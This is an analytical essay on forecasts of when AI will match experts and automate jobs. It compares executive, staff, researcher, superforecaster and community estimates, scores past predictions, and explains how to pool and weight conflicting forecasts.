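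Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, made an even vaguer prediction. He publishes the *State of AI Report* each autumn, with forecasts for the next twelve months and grades for the previous year's. The last of his nine forecasts in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it is the only one of the nine without a criterion for grading it.

Benaich usually grades his own forecasts strictly. Of his ten from 2025, he marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. One of the three wrong forecasts was that shopping by AI agents would take off, but their purchases fell short of the target of 5% of large retailers' online sales. "AGI 2027" has no such target, so at the end of 2027 one judge could apply Metaculus's weaker criteria and another LEAP's, and reach opposite verdicts on the same systems.

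Lee considers one defence of omitting the definition, that any choice would largely determine the result in advance. Benaich could have avoided that problem by giving two definitions and a date for each.

### How to test for hype

Critics often dismiss early dates from AI companies as hype. They may mean that company heads give earlier dates than they believe, or that they sincerely believe early dates because their business depends on them. Testing these two claims requires different evidence.

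Executives have reasons to give early dates. Investors value AI companies largely on what they expect the technology to do later, researchers who believe the decisive years are now have a reason to join a company now, and early dates attract attention. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, says AI is becoming the convenient explanation for any layoffs.

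But executives also have reasons to give late dates or play down the effects. A government that expects mass unemployment may restrict AI companies, and a frightened public may demand that it does. The fear of a public backlash may be exaggerated. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* found that telling US adults human-level AI could arrive within a few years barely changed their policy preferences.

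AI company leaders have motives both to exaggerate and to play down job losses, so a critic can find a motive for almost any statement. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, yet Axios reports that they took opposing public positions on job losses in May 2026. Amodei has also varied his message. Fortune (2026) quotes him in May saying that when AI does most of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. In June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, then reported no significant effect on the American labor market so far.

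Comparing executives with their staff is one way to test whether the executives' dates are sincere. If Amodei were exaggerating for investors, his employees should privately expect less than he predicts in public. In the August poll, most staff expected unemployment above 12% in 2030, which is within or above the range he gave in 2025, so the poll shows no sign of such a gap.

This is decent evidence that Amodei means what he says, but weak evidence that he is right. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that he leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks nicknamed "Dario Vision Quests". Staff who share his forecast may have got it from him, or may have joined because they already held it, as happens in the AI safety community.

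People who speak against their employer's interest are more informative. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Claude, expects AI to match or surpass top experts in most fields around the end of 2027, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ việc*. He also wants companies to slow their most advanced research to about a quarter of its current pace, which someone trying to raise Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to request. He expects mass unemployment to lag behind expert-level AI, especially in physical work, which needs robots and factories.

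If company heads were sincere but biased, their predicted dates would repeatedly prove too early. However, counting failed predictions today would make them look biased toward early dates even if, as a group, they were not. A prediction for 2025 can already have failed, while a prediction for 2045 can be shown to be too late only if the event has already happened. A better test would compare company heads with outsiders who forecast the same event at the same time.

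### What staff see at work

Staff can reply that they expect rapid automation because they already see it happening. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In October, it published a study of its workforce. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports from that study that Claude writes over 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase.

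The 26% depends heavily on the word "led". In the August poll, the median employee thought AI was already doing 51% of the work needed to build a leading model, and would do 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% by 2030. Both August figures can be right if Claude carries out many tasks that people still direct. But the share of AI research attributed to AI nearly doubles with the change of wording, so neither figure shows how many researchers Anthropic could do without.

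Some of Claude's work is also extra. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to its coding tool were small fixes that people would normally have put off. These tasks raise the share of work done by AI without taking work away from people.

By August, AI agents directed by employees worked about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. But TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spends around 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the agents' hours include that waiting, the ratio of six falls to about 1.2 hours of active work for each human hour.

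The productivity figures vary widely by type of work. Between December 2025 and May 2026, output per person grew as follows:

| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices processed per accounts employee | 1.4 times |

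Counting code changes is a poor way to measure useful work, because five small changes may achieve no more than one large one. Code quality seems to have held up, since Zhou reports that engineers reversed or deleted code from agents about as often as code from people. Anthropic compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and the adopters' output rose sharply after they started using them. Any differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a rise that coincided with adoption. The gain in sales could be due as much to demand for Claude as to Claude's help.

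The bottom half of the table is more relevant to intellectual work in general than the top half. Deals and hires depend on other people's decisions, as does much of the structural engineer's work with clients and building authorities. If AI speeds up such work by only 40% or 70% at a company that gives its staff the newest models, a forecast based on programming will be too early for many office jobs.

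AI's effect on hiring is clearer for junior employees, whose share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026. About a third of managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic's total technical staff kept growing, so AI has so far changed whom the company hires more than how many people it employs.

Access to unreleased models doesn't by itself explain why staff expect so much more from AI than the public does. As TecnoAndroid points out, that access should also have led staff to rate today's AI more highly, but on the harder tasks they didn't. Staff may have rated only released models, or they may have learned less about AI's current abilities than about how fast it improves from one model to the next. Knowing the rate of improvement is most useful for forecasts of the next year or so, and much less useful for 2030.

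McCrory thinks Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens there could show what other employers should expect. If he is right about time saved, then among Americans who use AI at work, the share who say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less should rise from 26% to nearly 60% by about February 2028.

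## How earlier forecasts have turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to judge the predictions. Researchers' forecasts were more accurate than their reputation suggests for tasks they thought were close, but very inaccurate for the mathematics they thought was decades away. The record is much weaker evidence of when machines will replace workers.

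### The famous misses and the poll few people remember

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to what AI Impacts now calls full automation of labor (FAOL). Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying it would take three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

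These optimistic predictions dominate the history because they were so wrong and because the optimists were the ones who published dates. Most of the field was more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and most of them correctly did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His poll covers about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980.

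The same problem affects the best-known study of old predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and seem to have entered Michie's whole poll as one prediction, which gives his 67 scientists the same weight as one magazine interview.

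Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the person was writing in. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and both from people already known to be wrong. (They also tested the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.)

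The conclusion about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts said. That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the study. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

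Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups clearly differ. Researchers who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The new table removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that any group was accurate.

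Armstrong and Sotala also argued more generally that experts need quick feedback to judge well, and that experts forecasting human-level AI get none for decades. The error does not affect this argument. A better test therefore needs many smaller forecasts with nearer dates, which AI Impacts has been collecting since 2016.

### Eleven tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

The tasks below follow a fixed rule, to avoid favoring forecasts that make the researchers look foolish. They include every task for which the 2016 and 2023 papers give a date in their abstracts, but not whole jobs such as surgeon. They also include the tasks with the two earliest and two latest dates among the 32 in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the task with the latest date among the 39 that Grace and colleagues list for 2023. The year shown for each task is the one by which the researchers gave it an even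 chance of being feasible.

| Task | Survey | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds*, a video game | 2016 | 2019 | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | On time (2019) |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Early, by about three years |
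| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2016 | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Early, by more than twenty years |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | about 2060 | Early, by more than thirty years |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 | Early |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2023 | 2028 | Early |
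| Write a song that listeners take for a star's new release | 2023 | 2028 | Open |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | Early, by 24 years |

Some of these verdicts involve judgment. AI has to build the payment site from a written specification, with no further human help. Nobody seems to have tested that formally, but coding agents could easily build a small shop that uses a standard payment service by 2026. The 2016 theorem task also requires AI to choose which theorems to prove, and its ability to do that is less well established than its ability to prove them. The best-seller question may remain unresolved for a long time, because a book's sales depend on its author's fame as well as on the text.

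Researchers' forecast of when AI would be able to write an essay was either exactly right or three years too late, depending on how their answers are combined. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), which grades the forecasts for all 32 tasks, Scott Alexander uses the median answer, 2023, and judges it correct. The survey paper uses the average of the fitted curves, which gives 2026.

Of the eleven tasks, six were achieved earlier than researchers forecast and one later. This count can make researchers seem too cautious, because a task forecast for 2050 can be early in 2026 but can't yet be late. Of the four tasks with forecast dates up to 2026, one was early, one was late and two were about on time. The large errors were all in mathematics.

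### Scoring the whole list

A *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a set of probabilities by averaging their penalties. As described for the LEAP panel, each penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI essay writer a 70% chance of arriving by 2023 and a laundry-folding robot 40%. If only the essay writer arrives by then, her penalties are (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and 0.4² = 0.16, which average to a Brier score of 0.125. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

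Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the researchers' forecasts for the 32 tasks six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI could do ten of them, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.19. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.27 if they had expected two thirds as long, so they had the overall pace about right.

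The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. A forecaster who knew only that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks, and gave every task the same 31% chance, would have scored about 0.21. That is barely worse than the researchers' score, although Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their score slightly worse. AI advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

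Alexander found a similar balance in the 2016 answers, with six tasks early and six late. The 2022 survey did much worse when he graded it. By his count, AI had already done nine of the tasks, and respondents had dated all nine too late. AI could do some of them before the survey began. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, could do five more tasks, which respondents had placed four to ten years away.

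Researchers are unlikely to have become worse at forecasting in the six years between the surveys. Alexander suspects that many of them give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for a task of medium difficulty, whatever year they are asked. If so, their predicted dates should have moved six years later, whereas fixed dates would not have moved. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between the two. The good score in 2016 may therefore be partly luck, because a habit of saying "about seven years" happened to fit what came next.

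### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants tried to persuade one another and could revise their answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

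Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had given to what happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
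|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts gave these outcomes about a 25% chance and superforecasters about 10%. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier penalty was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

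The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the result was still no better than extending the current trend.

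LEAP's researchers hope to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought the rest of the century would be. Accuracy could still be related to forecasts of AI dates, which that comparison didn't cover. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters were further off on the tests, which is some reason to trust their date less. But only about two dozen experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only nine of them specialised in AI.

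### A mathematics problem due in 2050

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a breakthrough whose date nobody could predict. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, according to Murphy and colleagues, 60% by 2040. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives 50% in 2037 or 2038. A quarter of experts gave less than 30% for 2040, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster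 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, five mathematicians from the field decide whether AI's help was substantial if this is unclear.

AI solved two of the problems before the end of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a group of AI agents produced it. Scientific American reports that the solution settles the prize problem as written, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questions how OpenAI so quickly arrived at an approach that he and a colleague had been developing.

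That colleague was Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. On 20 November he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The median LEAP expert had given a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. One such surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But other groups were wrong in the same direction. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had expected a problem like this to be solved in 2050. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that a week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters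 still expected it in 2035.

Mathematicians also underestimated AI's progress. In Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he had never thought he would live to see a proof of even a weaker version of that challenge. An OpenAI model found such a proof in October. Terence Tao's forecast was much closer. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published before these results, he expected AI to go through thousands of conjectures within a few years and solve a few high-profile ones.

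Two Metaculus questions show how much the wording matters. On isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI?* (2020), forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that the next problem solved would be solved by AI. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, because AI has to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median forecast from only 17 people was December 2035. The Riemann proof doesn't obviously meet those terms, since Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to pay the prize either. Its president told the BBC, as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, that the institute wrote its rules before AI could do such things.

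### From solved problems to replaced workers

Experts expected AI's progress in mathematics to take decades longer than it did. AI also improved faster than forecast on the tests, and it beat the panel's expectations on METR's software benchmark. But forecasts of when technology will be put to use have often been too early, so the error on mathematics doesn't mean experts are also decades too slow on jobs.

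Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a technology that worked on schedule, at least in one city, but spread more slowly than forecast. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of the following year. Waymo was carrying passengers around Phoenix without a driver in 2020. But in 2025 the median LEAP expert expected self-driving cars to provide only 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, nine years after Zimmer's deadline.

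In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

Such examples are weak evidence against the surveys, because they come from famous individuals, two of whom were selling cars or rides. Company heads have missed dates for AI too. It is fairer to look at one group of people making both kinds of forecast, and the 2022 tournament allows this. The forecasters who underestimated AI on all four tests also overestimated green technology:

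| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts' figure for carbon capture was sixty times too high, so they weren't generally cautious about technology. They underestimated how fast results on software tests would improve and overestimated how fast plants would be financed and built. Office work lies somewhere between the two, because a law firm can adopt AI without building a plant, but it still has to reorganise its work and find someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

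Mathematics also suits AI in a way that most jobs don't. If a system solves a certain problem in only 1% of its attempts, and a computer can check each answer, 500 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one proof, which the checker will find. A client who ordered 500 reports on an old roof from a system that is right 1% of the time would need an engineer to check them all to find a good one. Nothing like Lean exists for checking whether a beam matches its drawing. In an engineer's work, and in driving, a system has to fail rarely, and its best result is weak evidence of how often it fails.

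The record therefore supports moving forecasts earlier for work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. It gives far less reason to move forecasts of when employers will replace people. The 2022 tournament may provide a more direct test in 2030, when its questions about labor force participation in rich countries can be scored. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would agree by then that AGI exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The same people will therefore be scored on both what AI can do and how many people still work.

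## Comparing short community estimates with longer expert surveys

Until the 2022 tournament's questions for 2030 can be scored, anyone who wants a date has to compare forecasts by different people about different events. AI safety leaders gave AI an even chance of being able to do most jobs by 2033. Published researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Disagreement about AI explains only part of the gap between those years.

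### The forecasts side by side

| Who answered | Event | Feasibility or adoption | When | Condition | How combined | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI: every task | Feasibility | Dec 2024 | Science continues undisturbed | Average of fitted curves | 2042 |
| Published researchers (AI Impacts) | FAOL: every occupation | Feasibility | Dec 2024 | None | Average of fitted curves | 2098 |
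| LEAP experts | AGI: nine tenths of the non-physical tasks in every desk job | Feasibility, by panel vote | Apr to May 2026 | AGI comes before 2100 | Median answer | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Feasibility, by panel vote | Apr to May 2026 | AGI comes before 2100 | Median answer | 2047 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | More than 90% of jobs | Feasibility | Feb 2026 | None | Median answer | 2033 |
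| Metaculus users | General AI: four tests | Feasibility | About July 2026 | None | Median, with recent forecasts counting most | Nov 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | All white-collar work | Feasibility | Nov 2026 | No deliberate slowdown | Range of individual forecasts | None (35% to 65% before 2028) |
| Anthropic staff | At least 80% of their own work | Feasibility | Aug 2026 | None | Share of people | None (over half expect it by 2030) |
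| Economists | Labor force participation | Adoption | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | None | Median answer | None (61% participation in 2030) |

Two pairs of rows can be compared fairly directly. The HLMI and FAOL rows come from the same survey and differ in the event and one instruction, and the two LEAP rows differ only in who answered. Most other pairs differ in several columns. The safety leaders' row differs from the HLMI row in event, respondents, date, condition and method, so at least five differences could explain the nine-year gap between 2033 and 2042.

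Only the economists forecast adoption, and their row has no 50% year because they forecast how many people will work. News reports still treat their answers as forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The headline of Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* suggests that economists are changing their minds, but the median forecast reported in the article is that participation will fall by only 1.6 points over five years. An economist could make that forecast and still accept almost any feasibility date in the table.

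### How much each cause contributes

The wording of the event has the largest measured effect on the forecast dates. The randomly assigned HLMI and FAOL questions produced dates 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024.

The form of the question had a smaller effect. In 2023, researchers who named years expected HLMI 17 years sooner than researchers who named probabilities. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same.

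How much forecasts differ between groups depends on which groups one compares. LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years before its experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts differed by two years (2028 and 2030) on when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks, while the public's median was 2037. Superforecasters don't always expect faster progress than experts, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' figure apparently rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so part of their doubt is about whether AI will reach that level.

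Sacher and colleagues found the widest gap between groups, with Anthropic's staff at 91% and the American public at 39% on a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

None of these comparisons is between safety leaders and published researchers. The closest is Müller and Bostrom's poll from 2012 and 2013, in which people at AGI conferences gave dates eight to ten years earlier than the other groups did.

A rough calculation can still narrow down how much the two groups disagree. The summit's organisers asked for the year by which the probability would reach 50% and took the median answer. Adamczewski lists researchers' answers to the same form of question from October 2023, with medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those answers need two corrections, because researchers' published dates had moved earlier by December 2024 and the summit's definition leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs. For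 the second correction, the table halves the remaining wait, since respondents to the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected AI to be able to do 90% of tasks in half the time it would need for 99%.

| Step | Starting from HLMI | Starting from FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median answer, October 2023 | 2043 | 2093 |
| After the shift in the published date by December 2024 | 2038 | 2075 |
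| After halving the remaining wait | about 2031 | 2050 |
| Safety leaders' median answer, February 2026 | 2033 | 2033 |

The corrections remove slightly more than the whole gap if the HLMI answers reflect what researchers believe, but leave 17 years if the FAOL answers do. The summit's definition copies FAOL's wording about jobs, which is a reason to prefer the FAOL figure. Each correction is crude because it applies a shift from one survey to another. But the calculation shows that the size of the disagreement between the two groups depends mostly on why researchers expect occupations to be automated so much later than tasks, which remains unexplained.

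### Opinion or the date of fieldwork

Even the 17-year gap between the researchers and the safety leaders may come from when they were asked rather than from a difference of opinion. The safety leaders answered fourteen months after the researchers, whose HLMI date had once moved by thirteen years over a similar period. If AI Impacts had asked the researchers in February 2026, they might have given the same date as the safety leaders.

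LEAP offers some evidence against that. Its experts answered two to three months after the summit survey and still forecast AGI for 2050, under a definition that excludes physical work. So at least one group of experts expected slower progress than the safety leaders did at nearly the same time. The size of the difference is hard to judge because LEAP's definition includes every desk job and requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

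Asking both groups the same questions at the same time would separate differences of opinion from the effect of survey date. AI Impacts could ask a random tenth of its next sample the summit's question, and the summit's organisers could ask their attendees the HLMI and FAOL questions in the same month.

### Chances by one year instead of dates

Median years make groups look further apart than they are when probability builds up slowly. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL curve rises about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110. Two groups whose curves were that flat and only five points apart would report medians ten years apart. It is more useful to pick a year that matters and compare the chances each group gives for it, here 2033:

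| Forecast | 50% year | Chance by 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, general AI | Nov 2030 | about 60% |
| Safety leaders, more than 90% of jobs | 2033 | 50% |
| Published researchers in 2023, HLMI | 2047 | 18% to 24% |
| LEAP experts, AGI | 2050 if before 2100 | about 11% |
| Published researchers in 2023, FAOL | 2116 | 6% |

The Metaculus and LEAP probabilities are linear interpolations between published points, and the LEAP figure accounts for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For HLMI, 18% is the average answer of researchers who gave probabilities, and 24% comes from the curve that combines both forms of the question.

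The years by which the forecasts give a 50% chance span 86 years. Their chances for 2033 still differ by a factor of ten, but people can use them to make decisions. Suppose an association of structural engineers could spend $1 million now on retraining that would save its members $5 million if AI can do their work by 2033. The spending pays off on average if the chance is above 20%. Taken at face value, the Metaculus and safety leaders' figures justify the spending, the HLMI figure is borderline, and the other two figures are too low. An association that looked only at the researchers' median of 2047 would probably have dismissed 2033 without making this calculation.

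Comparing probabilities for the same year also shows how much the groups overlap. Among the researchers in 2023 who gave probabilities, the 85th percentile answer for HLMI within ten years was 50%. About one in seven of them therefore gave HLMI at least as high a chance as the median safety leader in 2026 gave the summit's event, which is easier to achieve. For FAOL, the 85th percentile answer was only 10%.

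### Combining two groups

A reader who trusts both groups somewhat may want to combine their forecasts into a single probability. Suppose a community gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2033 and a panel of experts gives it 15%. These figures are invented but close to the extremes in the table. With equal weights, the *linear pool*, which is the ordinary average, gives 37.5%. The odds-based pool, which uses the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 34%.

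The choice of weights makes more difference than the choice of pool:

| Weight on the community | Linear pool | Odds-based pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 23% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 34% |
| 75% | 49% | 47% |

The linear pool suits someone who thinks one group has the right probability but can't tell which. If 60% and 15% are equally likely to be right, the overall chance is 37.5%. The odds-based pool makes more sense for someone who thinks each group has part of the evidence and that very confident answers deserve extra influence.

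Both pools make sense only if the groups forecast the same event. If the community gives 60% to machines being able to do more than 90% of jobs, and the experts give 15% to machines being able to do every job, the average is not a forecast of either event, but it does set a limit for each. Machines that can do every job can also do more than 90% of them, so the experts must give the easier event at least 15%, and the equal-weight average for that event must be at least 37.5%. Likewise, the community can give the harder event at most 60%, so the equal-weight average for that event is at most 37.5%.

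### Setting the weights

Weighting groups equally is the natural default when nobody knows which forecasts better, but the result depends on what counts as a group. If three community sources each say 60% and one expert panel says 15%, weighting the four sources equally gives 49%. If the three community sources all rely on the same evidence, they should together get about the weight of one source, which lowers the average to about 37.5%. Shared errors, which make 59 people equivalent to far fewer independent forecasters, can affect whole groups in the same way. For example, Mowshowitz describes how METR's report on Anthropic led both the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano to revise their forecasts in November 2026. Treating the report and those revisions as three separate pieces of evidence would count one investigation three times.

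A more ambitious approach is to weight experts by their past accuracy. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which analysts first ask each expert *seed questions*, which come from the same field and have answers the analysts know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Over 20 seed questions, the true answer should fall outside her ranges about twice. If it falls outside ten times, she gets practically no weight, however narrow her ranges are. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

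For AI, the choice of seed questions would largely determine the weights. Questions about mathematics and software tests would favour people who expect fast progress, while questions about driverless taxis and carbon capture would favour people who expect slow adoption. Several questions can also depend on the same surprise, as the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament did, so a group can gain or lose a lot of weight from what is effectively a single success or failure.

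Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with people's views of long-range risk. Someone can forecast next year's test results well by extending a trend, but the date when most work will be automated also depends on whether that trend continues and how much of a job the tests leave out. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and nobody can fix it quickly for events decades away.

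How much the weights matter also depends on how much the groups disagree. If a model completes eight-hour tasks in 2027, LEAP's superforecasters will have forecast this more accurately than its experts. But moving all the weight from the experts to the superforecasters would make the panel's AGI date only three years earlier.

### What 2030 would show

Weights can change as events arrive or fail to arrive. Suppose a community gives an event a 50% chance by 2030 and an expert panel gives it 10%. A reader trusts them equally, meaning that she gives each an even chance of having the right probability. Multiplying her trust in each by the chance it gave to each outcome produces four cases:

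| Outcome by 2030 | Community is right | Panel is right | New trust in the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | 0.5 × 10% = 5% | 25 / 30 = 83% |
| It doesn't happen | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | 0.5 × 90% = 45% | 25 / 70 = 36% |

If the event happens, her trust in the community rises from 50% to about 83%. If it doesn't, her trust falls only to about 36%, because the community had said both outcomes were equally likely. Declaring the community wrong on the first day of 2031 would therefore be an overreaction. If the community had said 90%, her trust would fall to 10%, so confident forecasts are much easier to test.

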